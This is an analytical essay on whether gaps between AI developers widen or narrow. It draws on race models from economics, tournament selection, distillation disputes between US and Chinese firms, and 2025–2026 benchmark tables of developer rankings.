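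Formula 1 has used such a handicap since 2021. Teams placed higher in the championship get less time to test their cars' aerodynamics in wind tunnels and computer simulations. Since 2022, the champions have had 70% of a standard allowance, and each lower place has brought 5 percentage points more, up to 115% for tenth, which is about 1.6 times the champions' allowance. A team that deliberately finishes lower to get more testing also loses prize money.

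The results since then are mixed. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 despite having the smallest allowance, but McLaren, which had finished fifth in 2022, won the team championship in 2024. Neither result isolates the effect of the handicap, because Formula 1 also introduced a spending cap in 2021 and new rules for car design in 2022.

*Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues* (Davis, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence on financial rules, comparing four leagues from 1967 to 2023. Adopting maximum and minimum team payrolls together made win records more equal when the teams' home cities were similar in size, but not when they differed greatly. Sharing revenue had little effect. As a check, Davis and colleagues randomly reassigned the rules' dates, and only the result for minimum payrolls stood out clearly from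 chance. With only four leagues, they could not fully separate the effect of city size from differences between the sports. Still, the finding suggests that a modest handicap may do little among AI developers whose budgets differ many times over.

### What would count as a handicap in AI

A comparable rule for AI developers would give more help to less capable ones. For example, a government could reserve public computing power for developers behind the frontier, or require the leader to license its best model to them. The best-known public computing schemes instead select by type of applicant. The EU's AI Factories favour start-ups and smaller companies, and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource mainly serves researchers and teachers. A start-up with an excellent model can therefore still qualify for priority in the European scheme, and a large company doesn't gain priority by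 falling behind.

The EU and Californian rules for the most advanced models come closer to a handicap in one respect, because they place extra duties on developers near the frontier. But they apply to any developer above a threshold, whatever its rank, and lawmakers wrote them to reduce harm. They also give nothing to developers who are behind.

If a government reserved computing power for laggards, a leading developer would probably not hide a good model to get the computing power, because it would lose customers. A developer with no prospect of catching up would have less to lose and might deliberately do badly on the qualifying test. Zytnick's theorem suggests using scores from before the government announced the scheme. But models change every few months, so old scores would soon direct the help to the wrong developers, and using new scores would bring back the incentive to do badly.

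## Copying the winner and catching up with the leader

Developers that fall behind can already copy what the leader has done, which helps them somewhat without any government having to organise it. On the third view, the spread of capability depends mainly on how easy this copying is and on how hard leaders and followers work when the gap between them is small or large, so the selection rule matters only if it changes one of these.

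### Whether the leader or the follower works harder

Economists use models of research races to study how effort varies with the gap between competitors. In these models, two firms repeatedly choose how much to spend on getting ahead. If the leader spends more than the follower, the gap tends to grow, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. If the follower spends more, the gap tends to close and the lead may change hands.

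In the unpublished draft *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) gives a simple reason why a leader might work harder. Two players share a fixed sum, and each is ahead, level or behind. Suppose two rounds remain. At the end, a player gets 10 if ahead, 5 if level and nothing if behind. In each round, each player has a 30% chance of moving the gap one step in its own favour. An effort of e costs e, raises that chance by 0.2√e and lowers the rival's chance by the same amount.

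In the last round, each player spends 1 on effort if they are level but only 0.25 if one is ahead, because level players can gain 5 or lose 5, whereas a leader can only lose 5 and a follower can only gain 5. After subtracting this spending, entering the last round is worth 8.25 to a leader, 4 to a level player and 1.25 to a follower. In the first round, a leader therefore stands to lose 4.25, while a follower can gain only 2.75, because catching up leads to a level last round in which both players spend more. The leader spends 0.18 and the follower 0.08, but this difference lowers the follower's chance of catching up only from 30% to 27%, so luck still matters much more than the difference in effort.

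Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that, more generally, the race tends to move towards whichever state gives the two firms the greater joint payoff. In the example, the prizes always add up to 10, so the joint payoff is higher when one player is ahead only because the two then put in less effort.

Profits can strengthen or reverse this effect. Suppose a clear leader earns 10 and its follower nothing, while level firms earn 3 each. The leader would lose 7 if the follower caught up, and the follower would gain only 3, so the leader has more reason to work. If level firms earn 6 each, perhaps because they serve different customers, the leader would lose 4 and the follower would gain 6, so the follower has more reason to work.

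Joint profits alone don't determine which firm works harder. Budd, Harris and Vickers also found effects from the cost of effort, including the relief firms get from it when a race ends. In some of their simulations, the firms' efforts and the path of the race reinforced each other so strongly that the follower worked harder, even though every other effect favoured the leader.

Wibbens (2021), in *The Role of Competitive Amplification in Explaining Sustained Performance Heterogeneity*, uses a two-firm model to study in which industries the leader has more reason to invest than the follower. In the model, leads tend to grow when firms compete with resources that can serve any number of customers, lose value quickly and require large investments that firms can't recover. Leads tend to shrink when the resources have limited capacity, as factories do. Fast depreciation tends to widen leads even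 though it also wears away the leader's advantage, because it makes the resource more expensive to maintain, which in the model discourages the follower more.

AI developers compete with both kinds of resource. A trained model goes out of date within months, and its developer can't recover the training costs, which should favour the leader. Data centres have limited capacity, which should favour the follower.

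### Followers that try something different

A gap can also grow when both firms spend the same amount. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) studies two firms with fixed budgets that choose between two research paths. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. A leader that is far enough ahead therefore tries to choose the same path as the follower. The follower tries to choose the other, because it can catch up only if it succeeds when the leader fails.

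When both paths are equally promising, each firm picks between them at random. When one is slightly better, the leader takes it more often and the follower less often, so on average the gap grows. Suppose the better path succeeds 52% of the time and the other 50%, and the leader takes the better path in 60% of rounds and the follower in 40%. The leader then gains only one extra step on the follower every 250 rounds. The effect can't be much larger, because both firms would take a path that was far better.

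Cabral compares this to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader does best by copying the follower's course, but with more boats the best strategy is more complicated. Cabral suspects the same is true of research, so the result may not apply to a field with many AI developers.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in AI. Developers with little computing power try risky new algorithms, while leading developers may prefer proven methods. The suggested reason is different, however: a failed training run costs more when it is larger.

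### Level and unlevel industries

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) adds copying to the race. Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A follower that does no research still catches up at a rate h by copying, and doing research raises that rate. The gap never exceeds one step because the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances.

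A leader earns a profit of π and a follower earns nothing. Level firms earn π/2 each if they avoid competing on price, and nothing if they compete as hard as they can. Let Δ be the share of the leader's profit that a level firm does not get, so that Δ runs from 0.5 to 1 as competition increases. If firms don't discount future profits, each level firm innovates at a rate of

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

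and a follower innovates at a rate of

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

Either of two level firms can pull ahead, so a level industry becomes unlevel at a rate of 2n₀. It becomes level again at a rate of n₋₁ + h. In the long run, the industry therefore has a leader for a share of the time equal to

2n₀ / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h).

The next table applies these formulas with π = 0.5.

| Copying rate | Price competition | Research by each level firm | Research by a follower | Share of time with a leader |
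|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Weakest | 0.53 | 0.42 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Strongest | 0.82 | 0.29 | 77% |
| 1 | Weakest | 0.22 | 0.21 | 27% |
| 1 | Strongest | 0.41 | 0.06 | 44% |

Stronger competition widens the average gap between leader and follower. It lowers what firms earn when they are level, so they have more to gain from pulling ahead and followers have less to gain from catching up. Faster copying narrows the gap, even though all the firms do less research. Under the strongest competition, raising the copying rate from 0.2 to 1 cuts a follower's research by about four fifths, but the follower still catches up twice as fast.

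Aghion and colleagues studied competition in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data from 311 firms. They measured how far firms' productivity fell short of that of the most productive firm in their industry. When an industry's profit margins were one percentage point lower, which they took as a sign of more competition, this gap was about 0.9 points wider on average. One might have expected a narrower gap, since competition drives out the least productive firms. The result is only a correlation, because Aghion and colleagues used changes in government policy to separate cause from effect in their analysis of innovation but not in their analysis of the gap.

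Leaders in this model do no research, because automatic copying would cancel any further gain. Leading AI developers keep improving their systems, so a calculation for AI must include improvement by the leader.

### Where the gap settles

Suppose the leader gains v points a year, and that each year the follower closes a fraction c of the gap that existed at the start of the year. Then

next year's gap = (1 − c) × this year's gap + v.

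The gap stops changing when it reaches v/c, because the follower then recovers as much each year as the leader gains. With v = 20 and c = 0.5, that is 40 points. Two developers that start level are 20 points apart after one year, then 30, 35 and 37.5 points apart in the following years. If they start 100 points apart, the gap falls to 70 points after one year, then to 55 and 47.5. The starting gap therefore has little effect after a few years.

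| Leader's yearly gain | Fraction closed each year | Gap settles at | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 years |
| 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 2 years |
| 20 | 0.25 | 80 | 4 years |
| 20 | 0.8 | 25 | 1.25 years |

The gap in points widens when the leader speeds up or copying slows. The lag is 1/c years, where c is the copying rate, so only slower copying lengthens it. If the leader keeps speeding up, the gap in points never stabilizes. With yearly gains of 20, 30, 45 and 67.5 and a copying rate of 0.5, the gap grows from 20 to 40, 65 and 100.

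Copying can also stop the gaps from growing under the first-wins rule. With three players per contest, the leader wins at a rate of 3 and the median player at a rate of 0.75, so without copying the gap between them grows by 2.25 wins per unit of time. If every player also closes a tenth of its gap to the leader per unit of time, the gap between the leader and the median player settles at 2.25/0.1, or 22.5 wins. The rule still affects how the players are spaced after the gaps stop growing.

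This works only if followers recover more points when they are further behind. Suppose a follower can absorb at most 15 points a year, perhaps because it lacks the computing power for more. If the leader gains 20 points a year, a follower at that limit falls another 5 points behind each year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a limit near the frontier. Advances at the frontier came mainly from more computing power, while improvements in efficiency mattered most below it. The computing power needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A follower can therefore reach the leader's old level with far less computing power than the leader used, but still lack enough to reach the leader's current level. These results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

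*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which the gaps disappear. Followers' improvements must keep pace with the size of their gaps, and extra investment must bring ever smaller gains. In the simple calculation, v then falls towards zero while c doesn't, so v/c also falls towards zero.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which the scores of cheap and expensive models can also converge just because the measure has a maximum. The same models' scores might not converge on a measure without a limit.

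Raman and colleagues also estimated how fast developers catch up, using Arena scores in eight categories such as coding and mathematics. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained an additional 4.8 points there. The estimate controls for each developer's usual progress in each category and for each category's overall progress that quarter. Some of this catch-up may be a rebound from unusually low scores, but their checks suggest that noise alone can't explain it.

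If followers closed 48% of their overall gap with the leader at each release and released two models a year, a leader gaining 20 points a year would stay about 21 points ahead. With one release a year, the lead would be 42 points. These figures are rough because Raman and colleagues measured how developers catch up in their weak categories, which may be easier than catching up overall.

### Replacing the losers with copies of the winner

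Engineers use copying within a single project to improve programs and train models. In tournament selection, a method from evolutionary computing, they draw a small group at random from a population of candidates and copy the best one. The copies replace other candidates, and small random changes then add variety.

Suppose nine programs score from 1 to 9 and are randomly divided into the groups (2, 5, 9), (1, 4, 6) and (3, 7, 8). If engineers replace the two weaker programs in each group with copies of the best one, the scores become (9, 9, 9), (6, 6, 6) and (8, 8, 8). The table shows the results of copying a different rank instead.

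| Program copied in each group | Scores afterwards, three of each | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9, one of each | 5 | 2.58 |
| Best | 9, 6, 8 | 7.67 | 1.25 |
| Middle | 5, 4, 7 | 5.33 | 1.25 |
| Worst | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.82 |

When copies of the winner replace the losers, the spread shrinks whichever rank wins, though the choice of rank greatly changes the average. Under the first-wins rule, the spread grows because the winner of each contest moves further ahead while the losers stay where they are.

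The number of different programs also falls from nine to three. If the next round again divides the nine programs into three random groups, there is about a one in three chance that each group contains a copy of the top program. All nine would then become identical, and only random changes could produce anything new.

In the more common version, engineers draw a fresh group for each place in the next population, so a candidate can enter several groups or none. A candidate ahead of a fraction F of a large population leaves 3F² copies on average, by the same calculation as for winning rates under first-wins.

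One measure of lost diversity is the share of candidates that leave no copies. A candidate that averages 3F² copies has a probability of about e^(−3F²) of leaving none. Averaged over the population, this comes to 50%, compared with 37% if engineers picked candidates at random. A common formula gives 38.5% for groups of three because it uses only average numbers of copies. It takes the share of candidates that average less than one copy each (the lowest 57.7%) and subtracts the share of the next population that they produce (19.2%).

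Google DeepMind's population-based training, introduced in 2017, applies this idea to neural networks. It trains many networks at once with different settings, such as how strongly each network adjusts to new data. The system periodically replaces the internal values and settings of weak networks with those of strong ones. In one version, networks in the bottom fifth become copies of networks from the top fifth. The system then randomly changes the copied settings so that the copies develop differently.

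Later systems, in which a language model rewrites programs, limit which programs can replace others. FunSearch, from 2023, keeps separate groups of programs called islands. It regularly clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, combines islands with a method that keeps the best program of each type, even if programs of other types score higher. All these methods slow the spread of the current winner, because a weaker program may lead to a better one later.

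The same concern arises when AI developers copy one another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a model on answers from a stronger one. They warned that relying too heavily on this method could stifle innovation and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

### Distillation between developers

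The Shanghai researchers used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the output of one expensive query.

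Distillation copies only part of what makes a developer strong. Unlike a program in tournament selection, a company that copies a rival keeps its own staff, data and computing power. It can also combine what it learns from several rivals, and the resulting model may be better than theirs at some tasks.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to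 train Kimi K3.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". The advisory's details on DeepSeek don't fully support this. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies are referring partly to later versions.

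China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to let models learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). The spokesperson added that American companies' own technical reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the advisory provided no evidence.

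The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. The US agencies accept that it is a useful research technique but object to companies evading access restrictions and breaking terms of use. In talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

The Chinese point that copying goes both ways also matters for the size of the gap. If a leader learns as much from its followers as they learn from it, copying speeds up both sides without narrowing the gap.

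### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The gaps between Arena's leader and lower-ranked models have narrowed since 2024, but nobody has measured how much of this is due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

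Anthropic has given the most specific public figures. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assessed the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Lambert's assessment |
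|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Negligible effect on its next model |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Together with MiniMax, enough to meaningfully improve later training |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Together with Moonshot, enough to meaningfully improve later training |

Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at the corresponding stage of training. But Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to what the Chinese developers achieve in later training. Researchers have to work out how to use the data, and outputs from a strong model sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

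Epoch AI considered three ways followers might make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power: inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods and training on the leader's outputs. It doubts that followers will invent better methods than the leader, because developers with more computing power can run more experiments.

Followers can reproduce a method quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that learned a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. If the leader gains 20 points a year, it gains 5 points in that time.

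Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. It roughly estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold, but does not close it. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, how much of R1's ability they gained depended on their size and on the test. R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 94% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Judging by the mathematics scores alone would therefore overstate how well distillation works.

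The ability to do long tasks may be harder to copy than the ability to do short ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitating what a trained model does works badly over many steps, and that distillation can bring a follower closer to the leader's test scores without giving it the leader's ability to recover from errors. An imitator that makes a mistake in 1% of steps and can't recover from it would complete 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. A leader that makes as many mistakes but notices and corrects them would do much better on the long tasks, though a test of short tasks would hardly show the difference.

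Developers therefore combine distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which brings the larger gains. Lambert makes a similar point and adds that a developer has to generate most of the attempts with its own model. Distillation may save a follower much of the early work, but reinforcement learning still needs a lot of computing power.

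The leader can make copying harder. The US agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer could also keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers, but it would lose revenue. Lambert does not expect any leading developer to risk withdrawing general access through its programming interface.

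If such measures halved the fraction of the gap that followers close each year, from 0.5 to 0.25, the gap in the earlier example would grow slowly from 40 points toward 80, reaching 50 after one year and 57.5 after two.

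## Whether a high rank speeds up an AI developer, and how far apart developers are

The gap between developers depends on how fast the leader gains and how fast the others copy. In the physicists' first-wins model, the leader gains fastest because it ranks first, so the result applies to AI only if a high rank also makes a developer gain faster.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table, based on its data, shows the best score each of five American developers had reached by each of four dates.

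| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 130.8 | 129.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 | 145.8 | 146.9 | 133.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 146.9 | 133.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 September 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 156.2 | 155.2 | 3.0 |

OpenAI ranked first in January 2025. Over the next eight months it gained 7.3 points, while the other four gained 10.3 on average. It still ranked first in September 2025, and over the following year it gained 11.7 points, while the others gained 15.2 on average.

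In the year to September 2026, AI developers passed Pal and Pitman's test for staying together, because wherever the ranking was split, the developers below the split gained more on average than those above it. In the first eight months of 2025, they failed the test at the bottom of the ranking, because Meta gained only 4 points and fell behind.

These figures cover only five developers and two periods, and a developer whose score was low by chance tends to score higher the next time. A high rank may also help a developer grow while copying helps its followers more. But if first place has brought faster growth, the effect was too weak to show here.

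### Customers and investors

A high rank could bring in customers, whose payments help the developer stay ahead. Revenue is more unequal than capability. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, although the Chinese firms' best models are only months behind. Some of the revenue gap must come from lower prices and from customers who can't or won't buy from a Chinese company.

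Absolute quality seems to matter more to customers than rank does. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it ranked second among developers on the ECI, 3 points behind OpenAI. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) maintain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Moonshot ranked third and the model was 5 points behind the leader, but it scored almost 18 points higher than R1. Customers therefore seem to apply something closer to a minimum standard of quality than a rank-based rule.

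Anthropic's revenue also fits its overall rank poorly. Anthropic did not lead the ECI at any time between September 2024 and June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that its annualized revenue was above $65 billion by August 2026, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have won all of that business in its ten weeks at the top of the ECI. Its models may have ranked first in programming well before then, in which case rank within that market mattered more than overall rank.

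Price can decide between models of equal rank. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same top score of 53. A task cost $3.26 on average with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. A customer that switched from Fable to Astra because of these results would be responding to price, which a study of ranks alone would not measure.

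Investors may respond to rank more strongly than customers do. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a market value of $7 billion. By July it was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. It had released GLM-5.2 in June, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 was more than 10 points behind the leader on the ECI, so investors may have been rewarding first place among open models. But Z.ai was also the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, so investors had few similar shares to choose from.

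### Computing power

Computing power is probably the most important thing AI developers buy with money from customers and investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing power for December 2025 as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Chips used (millions) | 90% range | Best ECI score on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 155.1 |
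| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 153.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 150.0 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 133.0 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 146.9 |

The top three come in the same order on both measures. This could be because a high rank attracts computing power, or because computing power produces better models. Meta, by contrast, probably had more computing power than xAI even though its best model was 14 points lower, because it could draw on the profits of a very large parent company. Eight months later, Meta was only 7 points behind the leader. Its prior wealth let it recover, whereas under a first-wins rule it would have stayed behind.

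Some computing power goes from lower-ranked developers to higher-ranked ones. Epoch AI says that SpaceX, which bought xAI, now rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, both of which ranked above it. Anthropic has also been getting more computing power because demand for its models is growing quickly.

But customers use computing power as well as paying for it. OpenAI spent roughly half of its computing power in 2025 on running models for users, and a smaller share in 2024. Popularity therefore speeds up research only if customers pay for more chips than they occupy. OpenAI has managed this so far, since its total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

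Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's total, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. A newcomer with enough money can therefore rent capacity too, whatever its rank.

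For Chinese developers, law matters more than rank. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage at about tenfold, attributes it to Nvidia's dominance and export controls, and equates it with a lead of about seven months. If the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio of computing power, OpenAI's 2.8-fold advantage over xAI would give it a lead of about three months. The gap between them in September 2026 was 5.6 points, or nearly five months at the usual pace, so computing power may account for a good part of it.

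### Staff, usage data and help from AI

Analytis and colleagues would expect high-ranking AI developers to attract better staff, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Some of it points the other way, because well-known developers also lose people to new rivals. Cloutier and colleagues mention an exodus from Meta's research group to the French company Mistral in 2023, and former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Good researchers aren't enough by themselves, though, as Mistral's best model is 20 points behind the leader on the ECI.

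Usage data should favour OpenAI, whose products have around a billion users. There is little public evidence on how much this data improves a model, and Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 despite OpenAI's advantage. Rivals can also get some of the benefit by distilling OpenAI's models.

AI systems that help to build their successors could create a stronger feedback loop. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A developer four months behind on the same curve would use a sixteenth as much. Any difference in research output would be smaller, since the hundredth agent probably helps less than the first.

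This feedback would also depend mainly on absolute capability. A developer whose model can do useful research gains from it even if a rival's model is slightly better, and the developer can often buy access to the rival's model. Rank would matter more if leaders kept their best models for their own researchers. Up to June 2026, the ECI's highest score rose along a nearly straight line, with no sign that the leader was accelerating.

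### The field in September and November 2026

On 1 September 2026, two developers were clearly ahead of the rest on the ECI. The lags in this table are based on an assumed 14 points of progress a year.

| Developer | Best ECI score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
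| Alibaba | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 |

The six developers from Moonshot to Meta were within 2.2 points of one another, and the 90% range for a single score is usually wider than that, so their order means very little.

Artificial Analysis also gave Anthropic and OpenAI similar scores. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the top three models in July, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored 61, 60 and 59. After the tie in September, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in second place in November.

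Google's position in the table had changed by the third week of November, when it led the Arena leaderboard by 16 points over Meta, the next company. On Arena's scale, a 16-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer about 52% of the time. The best American models are therefore so close that many users could hardly tell them apart.

### The gaps between American and Chinese models, and between open and closed ones

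Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. We can use the September data to see how long each leading model of 2025 and early 2026 stayed ahead of all Chinese ones.

| Leading model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 |
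| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 |

Leads may have become a little shorter since mid-2025, but their measured length is sensitive to tiny differences in score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead lasted 3.8 months, until Alibaba's Qwen model beat it by 0.14 points. If Qwen had scored 0.2 points lower, the lead would have lasted 6.0 months.

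Kimi K3 is both the best Chinese model and the best open model in the September data, so comparing open models with closed ones is now almost the same as comparing Chinese models with the leading ones. Epoch AI's figures for the open-closed gap in October 2025 were three months and 7 points. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the average gap since January at four months and 8 points. Kimi K3 has since reduced the gap to about 5 points.

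The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. The gap also varies with the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, which had 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

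### Why some series narrow and others widen

In July 2026 it looked as if Chinese developers had nearly caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted Kimi K3's results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered a Mozilla report that estimated the gap at four months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

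These estimates can all be roughly right, because the gap shrinks whenever a follower releases a model and grows until its next release. Kimi K3's Arena score barely changed between early September and mid-November, but it went from 18 points behind the leader to 39 because better models came out. Anyone who measures just after a big Chinese release will find a narrow gap.

The estimated gap also depends on which Chinese model is compared. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The ECI gives a similar gap, since V4 Pro scores just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Kimi K3, released less than three months after V4 Pro, was only about four months behind on the ECI. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was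 at least four months behind and probably six.

Even for a single pair of models, the gap in months depends on how it is counted. DeepSeek released R1 one month after OpenAI released o1, the first model to score higher than R1. R1 scored 3 points below o1, which is 2.5 months of progress at the usual pace. But no Chinese model matched o1 until July 2025, so by that measure China took seven months to catch up. Counting back from a follower's release makes the gap seem shorter than counting forward until the follower matches the leader.

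The same lag in months also now means a larger gap in scores. Before reasoning models appeared, the ECI's highest score rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. The highest score now rises by 14 points a year, so the same lag equals about 8 points.

Other series disagree because they summarise different tests. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open models would catch up with closed ones on that date. Across 18 of the company's measures, however, Dborin found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come in coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it grew moderately. Scores also change when a company revises its tests, which is presumably why GPT-5.6 Sol's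 score on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 59 in July to 47 in September.

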